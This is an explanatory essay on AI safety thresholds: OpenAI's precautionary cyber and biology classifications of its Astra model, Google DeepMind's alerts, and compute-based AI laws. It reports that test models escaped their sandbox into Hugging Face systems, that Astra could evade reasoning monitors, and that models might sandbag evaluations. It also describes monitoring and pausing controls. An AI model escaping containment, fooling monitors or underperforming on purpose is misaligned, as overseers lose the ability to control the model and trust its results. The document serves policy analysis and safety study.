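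In June 2025 OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold in biology. It then began treating new models as High without having shown that they were. According to a copy of its system card wording kept by ConductAtlas, OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose "a precautionary approach". (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.)

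More than a year later, the biology precaution was still in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra refused some of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer:

| What the test covers | Score that suggests High | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
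|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four, but it passed the third only because of the way OpenAI counted refusals, which raised its score from 38 to 54 out of 60. OpenAI also thought the last two tests might have become too easy to be informative. It concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High and added that laboratory trials might change this. Elsewhere in the same card, it wrote that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, so someone who read only that passage would think OpenAI had shown that Astra reached that level.

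OpenAI kept the High safeguards because the evidence was inconclusive, but it ruled out the Critical ones based on low scores on new and rather indirect tests. It gave Astra four tests of biological design, three of them new, and the model fell short of the provisional threshold on each. OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical, though it described the thresholds for the three new tests as difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

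### Astra and the announcement of 7 August

OpenAI had placed Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High in cybersecurity. In testing, OpenAI found that Sol could discover flaws and build parts of an attack, but judged it to be below Critical.

After a few days of internal tests on Astra in August 2026, OpenAI decided it couldn't make the same judgement again. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It cited big advances in cybersecurity and in writing software independently, as well as experts' assessments. It published no scores, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI thought a Critical capability was likely or only possible.

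OpenAI tightened security around Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all work in which Astra acted independently. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

This was narrower than a complete halt, since work that met the new requirements could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described it as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework allows work to continue if OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard requires, but OpenAI writes that standard itself and was still working out its details while parts of the project continued.

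### Separating the threshold from the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was also dealing with an incident it had disclosed in July. Models other than Astra had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident showed that a model could do damage during testing, whether or not anyone had classified it as Critical.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed what the company had done about both problems. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring was using computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used, not 20% of OpenAI's total.

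OpenAI's statements make it possible to separate some of these measures by cause:

| Measure | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on running leading models in research systems if they could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI restored the work case by case |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | Ended before September |
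| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run | Both, according to the August statement | Restarted on 28 August |
| Monitoring of training and tests that use tools, for Sol and stronger models | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | Continued |
| Monitoring of every other use of Astra with tools | Judgement about the Critical threshold | Continued, and extended to customers |
| Strictest security for work with Astra | Judgement about the Critical threshold | Much of the work stayed paused until it complied |

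The reason for the two-week pause is the hardest to determine. In August OpenAI linked the pause to both problems, but in September it wrote that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen its training systems. The dates fit the September account. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the pause began by 4 August, before the company reached its judgement about Astra. The threshold therefore probably did not cause the pause, which was the most widely reported disruption in the episode.

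OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The article described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to develop models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's response that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary.

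The monitoring system also has a cautious default. When it flags a probable breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A mistaken pause does little harm, because staff can restart the work once they understand what happened.

### How OpenAI reached a finding

On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later.

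Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

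The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke through the defences of a widely used browser. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

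Other results in the system card show how far Astra had moved beyond its predecessor. Irregular, a security company, ran the first two tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
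| Working out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 69% | 99% |

But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A stricter reader could have concluded that a browser, an operating system and Irregular's less protected targets didn't meet that definition. Still, failing all seven challenges doesn't rule out substantial ability. A model that could solve a third of all challenges that hard would still fail seven randomly chosen ones about 6% of the time ((2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06). OpenAI had much better evidence in September than in August, but it still had to decide what "many" and "hardened" meant.

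### The safeguards at release

OpenAI kept the precautions it had taken in August and added others for public use. It trained Astra to refuse more dangerous requests, checked conversations for misuse, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to approved users. Another system monitored Astra for unauthorized actions and could stop them. When tested with requests designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and the leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

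A weakness of the monitoring is that it relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but this is reassuring only if it behaves the same way outside tests.

The safeguards also obstructed legitimate work. Security staff often need to show that a flaw can be exploited before they can decide how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks of this kind with its ordinary safeguards, and 92% for users approved through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI could therefore remove much of the obstruction by vetting users, without deciding that the model was less dangerous. In November it offered approved users a more specialised security model,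 *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in AI research, after judging that the September model had not. A model at that level has as much effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for admitting this but didn't expect the added monitoring and checks to be enough if they were badly needed.

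Later outside evidence supported the decision to keep the cyber safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The researchers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took just over five hours and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

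### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's alerts are meant to prompt action earlier, while the company still believes a model is safe. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert for the first of the company's cybersecurity levels. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the level itself but that a new version might reach it within months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind released it with extra safeguards while continuing to study how much help it could give. In November, Gemini 3 Pro reached the cybersecurity alert, and the company again judged the model to be below the level itself.

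The Deep Think decision closely resembles OpenAI's treatment of its biology models, since both companies added safeguards while unsure whether a model had reached the dangerous level. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, Google DeepMind believed it could still rule that level out, and it used the alert to prepare. Under its 2026 framework, an alert doesn't automatically trigger the full safeguards, and the company can sometimes raise the alert threshold instead.

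### How each design can fail

Someone who sees a 2% chance that a model has crossed a threshold and someone who sees a 60% chance could both honestly say "we cannot rule it out." OpenAI hasn't published a probability at which the phrase applies, so outsiders can't check whether it would use the same standard for a model it was in more of a hurry to release. Depending on whether a company sets the standard too low or too high, it will add safeguards to almost everything or act only when it is nearly certain.

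The judgement can also come too late. Critical safeguards are supposed to protect a model during development, but Astra was already in use inside OpenAI when the company realised the model might need them. Pausing the work limited the danger from then on, but couldn't protect anyone from what the model might already have done.

A margin fixed in advance is meant to prevent this, provided it is wide enough. If a model's score can rise by g points a month, the company tests every t months, and it needs p months to prepare safeguards, the margin has to be at least

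g × (t + p)

Suppose the dangerous level is 80 points, scores rise by 3 points a month, tests are two months apart and safeguards take four months to build. The margin must be 18 points to cover those six months, so the alert should be set at 62. If progress then speeds up to 6 points a month, a model that scored just under 62 at one test will score about 74 at the next. It will reach 80 a month later, three months before the safeguards are ready.

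Progress in AI can be more sudden than that. On OpenAI's test of software like its own, Sol broke one of 22 targets and Astra broke ten. Sol would not have triggered an alert set at five, and Astra would have been at twice that level when first tested. Companies can reduce the problem by testing unfinished versions during training, which shortens t, and by preparing safeguards before any alert, which shortens p.

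Choosing the right margin requires knowing g, and Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer partly because it couldn't predict how fast dangerous abilities would grow. The score also has to measure the right ability. Astra's 100% on the public hacking test partly reflected its memory of old flaws, so an alert based on that test could have gone off because of recall rather than hacking ability. A model could also avoid setting off an alert by deliberately doing badly on the test.

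If several models reach the alert threshold and turn out to be safe, raising it may be sensible, because an alert that every model triggers doesn't help staff identify the dangerous ones. But each increase reduces the safety margin, and Google DeepMind decides on it when a model is ready for release and a higher threshold would be convenient. To justify the increase, the company has to show that the model is still far from dangerous, which is the same kind of judgement that OpenAI found it could no longer make about Astra.

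## Computing-power thresholds and risk assessment duties in AI law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tested their models when they chose safeguards for them. Legislators must first decide which developers have to test and assess their models. The European Union, California and New York decide this mainly by the amount of computation used in training. Their laws treat a model above a fixed computation threshold as potentially dangerous and require its developer to assess the risks of that particular model.

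Legislators count computation in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 29 days. A developer has to book the chips and choose the model's size before training, so it knows well before release whether the model will exceed the computing-power threshold, but it can't know that early how the model will score on a virology test.

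### The European presumption and how to contest it

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the European market. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the rule as it stood in July 2026, lists two grounds for classifying a model this way. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

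The presumption shifts the burden of proof. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has to notify the Commission regardless of evaluation results. A model below that threshold still belongs in the category if evaluations show high-impact capabilities, and its developer then has to notify the Commission too.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition for systemic risk, or of the day the developer learns that it will. The notice can therefore fall due before training ends, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines. The developer may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds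 the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the guidelines require these arguments to rest on the model's capabilities. On that reading, a developer can't avoid the assessment by promising good safeguards, which makes sense because the assessment is meant to examine them. As with the extra safety margin for children in American pesticide law, legislators wrote a cautious default into statute without saying how much evidence is needed to override it.

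Challenging the presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities should become easier as the model ages, because those capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models. A model trained with just over 10²⁵ floating-point operations that was near the frontier in 2024 may be far behind it two years later. The Commission can also change the threshold, and must do so when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date.

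For models below the threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include a model's size, its training data, its test results, how independently it can act, and how many businesses and people use it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

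No successful challenge or designation below the threshold appears to have become public by early December 2026, so developers have no precedent for how strong an argument must be. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should eventually show how it handles challenges and designations.

### What a covered developer has to do

Developers in the category must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. PPC Land (2025) reproduces the Commission's summary of these duties. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or which results are acceptable. A Code of Practice from 2025 describes one way to comply, but developers may choose another.

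Under the Code, a developer has to make a case-specific assessment of at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, it gathers evidence, estimates the risk and compares the estimate with acceptance criteria it wrote beforehand. The criteria must include a safety margin for weak tests, changes in the model and safeguards that work less well than expected. But the Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so developers face the problem that led Anthropic to drop its sixfold buffer.

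The Code also lets developers skip some of the usual work, such as evaluation by independent outsiders, for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed. Roughly, the newer model must score no higher on relevant tests, and the developer must know of no difference that would make it more dangerous. This saves effort on minor variants, but if the original assessment missed a danger, the mistake will carry over to every model that relies on it.

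Developers must also decide who in the company is responsible for each part of risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership of risks, support and monitoring, and assurance. Giving these roles to different people makes it harder for those who want to release a model to be the only ones judging its test results.

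Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the European Commission's AI Office still cannot see enough of the choices developers make. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The Red Book committee sought similar disclosure for chemicals in 1983, when it asked agencies to acknowledge which of their assumptions were policy.

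The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, test models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, on 24 August, and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions. The EU's plan to postpone other parts of the Act doesn't directly affect these powers. Staffing may limit them more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this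 work by 2030.

### California, New York and the federal accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions taking effect in 2027. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. A developer above the threshold must publish a safety report with each new model of that size and report serious incidents to the state. If the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage.

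Each company sets the capability thresholds in its framework and chooses how to test for them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this as a way to learn. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, so the law lets companies design their own methods, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies power to check it.

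Brookings notes that the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation. This makes voluntary promises binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little, and their frameworks were already vague before anyone could fine them for breaking one.

Unlike the European law, SB 53 doesn't let developers seek an exemption for a large model or let officials extend the law to a small one. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definitions. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. From 2027, a state department will report each year on whether the thresholds need changing, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

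New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too leaves developers to write their own frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California and the European Code vary the deadline by severity. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given courts and officials a standard of acceptable risk to apply. Later amendments removed the ban. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

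California may take some of these choices away from developers. In November 2026 the state published recommendations under which it would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training and before release. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, but a law that Governor Newsom signed in September already provides for certifying independent organisations to review models (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

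The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

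### How closely computing power tracks danger

When legislators drafted the AI Act, a model's initial training on large amounts of text accounted for 90–99% of its training computation, and more of this training reliably produced a more capable model. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that the link between computation and capability has weakened because developers now get much of their progress from later training in reasoning, from synthetic data, and from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Laws often leave out some of that computation. The AI Act's recitals count synthetic data and fine-tuning, so the same model can have a higher total in Europe than under a narrower counting method.

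Better algorithms also reduce the computation that a given ability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, an ability that takes C operations today will drop below a line L after

ln(C ÷ L) ÷ ln r

years. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations and r is 3. Developers could produce it below the American line after one year and below the European line after about three. If r is 6, it takes about seven months and just under two years.

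As budgets grow, more ordinary models exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover models that are no longer remarkable while missing efficient new ones.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. The count includes later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that relays a clarification from social media. California also counts later training, so the low figures don't come from leaving it out.

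The consequences depend on where a model falls:

| Operations used in training | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | Covered only if evaluations show high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it | Below the line |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to have systemic risk, but the developer may contest this | Below the line |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Presumed to have systemic risk, but the developer may contest this | Above the line |

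Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so some of these Claude models could in principle be below the European threshold too. The European law presumes that it covers any of them that took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. It also covers a model below 10²⁵ if the model has frontier-level abilities.

In California, SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic, since "most" suggests that at least one of its models is above 10²⁶. But the duty to publish a safety report applies only to each new model above that threshold, so most of the year's Claude models would be exempt. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. A rival that built equally capable models and kept all of them under 10²⁶ would have no duties under SB 53, however high its revenue. New York's threshold leaves a similar gap.

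In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's computing-power threshold, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also said that only a few models exceeded the threshold by outside estimates, but that other major developers would probably cross it soon. Kaplan's figures suggest that algorithmic progress let Anthropic stay below the threshold for longer than people expected.

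They also qualify the claim that a computing threshold is hard to dispute. The arithmetic is simple, but the developer holds the records. If outsiders have overestimated Claude's training compute for years, a regulator would find it equally hard to notice that a developer had understated its total, unless the regulator could inspect the logs.

### The case for keeping the line

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the main argument for using computation despite these problems. It holds that a computation threshold should identify models that deserve scrutiny, and that evaluations should then inform the choice of safeguards. It also recommends updating the threshold and combining it with other measures. A law can't easily use dangerous abilities as its only trigger, because nobody knows whether a model has them until someone tests it. A computation threshold avoids this problem by determining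 which models a developer has to test.

Using a computing-power threshold to trigger risk assessment answers the complaint that large models may be harmless. In Europe, the developer of a harmless large model must assess its risks and may end up in a dispute with the Commission, but the law doesn't require any particular safeguard. The threshold doesn't answer the complaint that small models may be dangerous, since a developer below it may never have to look for a danger. EPA had the same gap when its programmes treated chemicals with too little data as if they posed no risk worth regulating.

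A screening test is safe only if it is cautious, as the National Research Council's advice on air pollutants implied. The European threshold is more cautious than California's, which is ten times higher. The Commission can also correct mistakes, whether a model was wrongly covered or wrongly left out, while California has no way to correct a mistake about a single model. California's higher threshold does spare smaller developers paperwork, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition imposes unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. But California already has a revenue test that protects small companies from its heaviest duties, so it could lower the computing threshold without imposing a full framework on them.

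Epoch AI gives raising the computing-power threshold over time as the alternative to covering ever more models. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but if efficient models continue to improve, the law would miss more capable models trained with less computing power. Legislators could avoid that by adding a trigger based on test results or number of users, as the EU has done.

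In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

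## When a default works better and when a tailored analysis does

A developer that can't tell how dangerous a model is can still work out how likely the danger would have to be to justify a safeguard. Knowing that probability helps the developer decide whether a default is good enough or a tailored analysis is worth the effort.

### The break-even rule

A safeguard is worth having if

probability of harm > cost of the safeguard ÷ harm it would prevent

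Suppose a model might cause a $10 billion loss over the next year, and a $20 million safeguard would halve that loss. The safeguard would prevent $5 billion of damage, so it is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above $20 million ÷ $5 billion, or 0.4%. Decision-makers only need to know whether the probability is above that threshold.

US government guidance tells agencies to do a break-even calculation when they can't put a value on an important benefit. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, imagines a $5 billion regulation meant to prevent a $1 trillion financial crisis. It breaks even if it cuts the chance of a crisis by half a percentage point. He thinks the method works best when officials can at least put an upper or lower bound on the benefits.

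Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, suggests that officials who are too unsure to give a best estimate may be just as unreliable about the bounds, and that they tend to leave out unlikely disasters. He cites the failure to foresee that terrorists might fly jets into buildings or that a tsunami might cause a reactor meltdown. Leaving out such disasters is a serious problem for AI, because a small chance of a very large loss can account for most of the average loss.

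The rule also calls for the probability of harm, while developers test for ability. Suppose a model above a capability threshold has a 5% chance of causing the loss and a model below it has almost none. The chance of the loss then reaches 0.4% when there is an 8% chance that the model has crossed the threshold (0.4 ÷ 5). The answer depends heavily on what the safeguard costs:

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Chance of the loss at which it pays | Chance of having crossed the threshold at which it pays |
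|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| $20 million | 0.4% | 8% |
| $100 million | 2% | 40% |
| $500 million | 10% | Never, because even a model above the threshold has only a 5% chance of causing the loss |

If the safeguard costs $2 million, someone who sees a 2% chance that the model has crossed the threshold and someone who sees a 60% chance should both want it. A default works well here because they don't need to settle their disagreement. If the safeguard costs $100 million, they reach opposite conclusions. A default would then require spending a lot of money on safeguards for many harmless models, and the people paying would have a strong reason to weaken the default.

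This gives "cannot rule out" a definite meaning. For the $20 million safeguard, ruling out the threshold means showing that the chance that the model has crossed it is below 8%. Weaker evidence of safety would be enough if the safeguard cost more.

### What a study is worth

*The Value of Information* (Masinter, 2020) defines the value of information as the difference between a decision's average outcome with the information and without it. A study therefore has value only if at least one of its possible results would change the decision and would arrive in time to do so.

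Suppose the chance of the $10 billion loss is 1%, so the $20 million safeguard is worth having. A three-month study is equally likely to lower the estimate to 0.1% or raise it to 1.9%. Only the lower result would change the decision, because the developer could then drop the safeguard. If the lowest possible estimate were 0.5%, the study could not change the decision, however rigorous it was.

The developer can skip the study, do it before adding the safeguard, or do it with the safeguard in place. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the average costs, leaving out the cost of the study, are:

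| Plan | Safeguard plus preventable losses over the year |
|---|---|
| Keep the safeguard all year and do no study | $20.0 million |
| Do the study first, without the safeguard | $21.9 million |
| Do the study with the safeguard in place | $14.4 million |

Three months without the safeguard cost $12.5 million in expected losses, and three months with it cost $5 million. The remaining nine months cost an average of $9.4 million under either plan with a study. The study is therefore worth up to $5.6 million if the developer adds the safeguard first, but is worse than no study if the developer waits.

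This is the best argument for precautionary activation, which Anthropic chose for Claude Opus 4. But it depends on the developer being able to save money by switching the safeguard off after a reassuring study, which it can't do if it has to pay the whole $20 million in advance.

Toxicologists have started to account for delay in the same way. In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) developed a method that EPA (2023) used to compare a five-day animal study with the usual two-year one. Devito, Harrill and colleagues (2024) concluded in *EPA Value of Information Report* that getting an answer sooner significantly benefited public health. When decisions are due soon, making tests five times faster can help many times more than making them five times cheaper, according to *A Framework that Considers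 the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*.

Simon, Ryman and Becker argue in *Value of information case study* that a generic safe dose, which requires no new animal study, does at least as well as the five-day test. They worked with the American Chemistry Council, whose members would save on testing, but the result fits the logic of the break-even rule, since a rough answer now can be better than a precise one later.

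### Conditions that favour one approach or the other

Low cost is the clearest reason to use a default, but the price of a single safeguard can be misleading. Fifty safeguards at $20 million a year each cost $1 billion a year, and a developer's accounts leave out the work that safeguards prevent users from doing. Before arguing about whether a model needs a safeguard, it is worth trying to make the safeguard less burdensome, as OpenAI did by vetting users who do security work.

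The case for acting before the evidence is complete is strong when the harm would be irreversible, as it might be once people have downloaded a dangerous model. But caution can also have irreversible effects. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) weighs lasting climate damage against money that an over-cautious society can't get back. *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* (Center for Growth and Opportunity, 2023) asks agencies to consider how hard a rule would be to repeal and what they might learn by waiting. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) found that the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention only under restrictive conditions. These are good reasons to hesitate over a permanent law, but they matter much less for a filter that a company can turn off next month.

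Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks that if nobody can assign probabilities, guarding against the worst case makes most sense when it sacrifices little. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, banning it would be odd. He warns that eliminating every worst case from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains. By his test, a narrow filter on questions about weapons is much easier to justify than a halt to development, because it sacrifices less.

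A regulator with thousands of similar decisions to make can't study each one closely. If a full analysis costs $5 million, studying 1,000 chemicals costs $5 billion. American reactors, however, shared a few basic designs, so one good cooling model could serve many plants. An error in a widely used default affects every decision that relies on it. AI developers release few leading models but many variants of them. It makes sense to analyse each leading model closely and use a default for its variants, provided that someone occasionally tests a variant to see whether the default still holds.

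Good evidence favours a tailored analysis only if it bears on the question in doubt. Experiments on reactor cooling measured what the Commission wanted to know, so it could safely relax some of its assumptions. With formaldehyde, increasingly detailed animal data cut the risk estimate almost fiftyfold, and then data on people raised it about fortyfold. But a regulator that insists on excellent evidence can preserve a bad default simply because nobody pays for the research. EPA's practice of replacing one part of an uncertainty factor at a time is a good compromise. An AI developer could likewise use a measurement of how well its safeguards resist attack while keeping a cautious assumption about how many people will try.

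Rapid change makes a tailored analysis go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the choice between pausing for safety research early or later. Early research protects more of the development that follows, but it loses more of its value before developers reach a given stronger model. Later research can benefit from better AI, but it provides no protection against the earlier dangers. Defaults also go out of date, as when California's computing threshold was missing some leading models within a year of the law taking effect.

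Developers hold most of the data on their models. A cautious default gives them a reason to produce it, as the children's margin did for pesticide manufacturers, but they can still avoid studies that might show a larger danger. Such a default therefore works better if outsiders can also run their own tests.

A tailored analysis leaves more room for manipulation because its author makes more choices, such as which attacker to imagine and what to compare the model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns about developers who judge only the risk a model adds to a baseline that keeps moving. If a developer accepts each new model because it is only 20% riskier than the last, the risk is about six times as high after ten models (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Developers can also game fixed rules, for example by training a model with slightly less compute than the threshold. In both cases,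 the main protection is to have someone other than the developer check the choices.

### How far the comparison with chemicals and reactors goes

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched all US federal agencies for useful comparisons. They scored each agency on features such as its staff's expertise, its fines against large companies, and how often its rules mention risk assessment and uncertainty. The EPA came first, with nearly twice the score of the next agency on one version of the scale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was in the top 5%. A high score is evidence that an agency dealt with similar problems, but the researchers caution that it isn't evidence that the agency solved them well.

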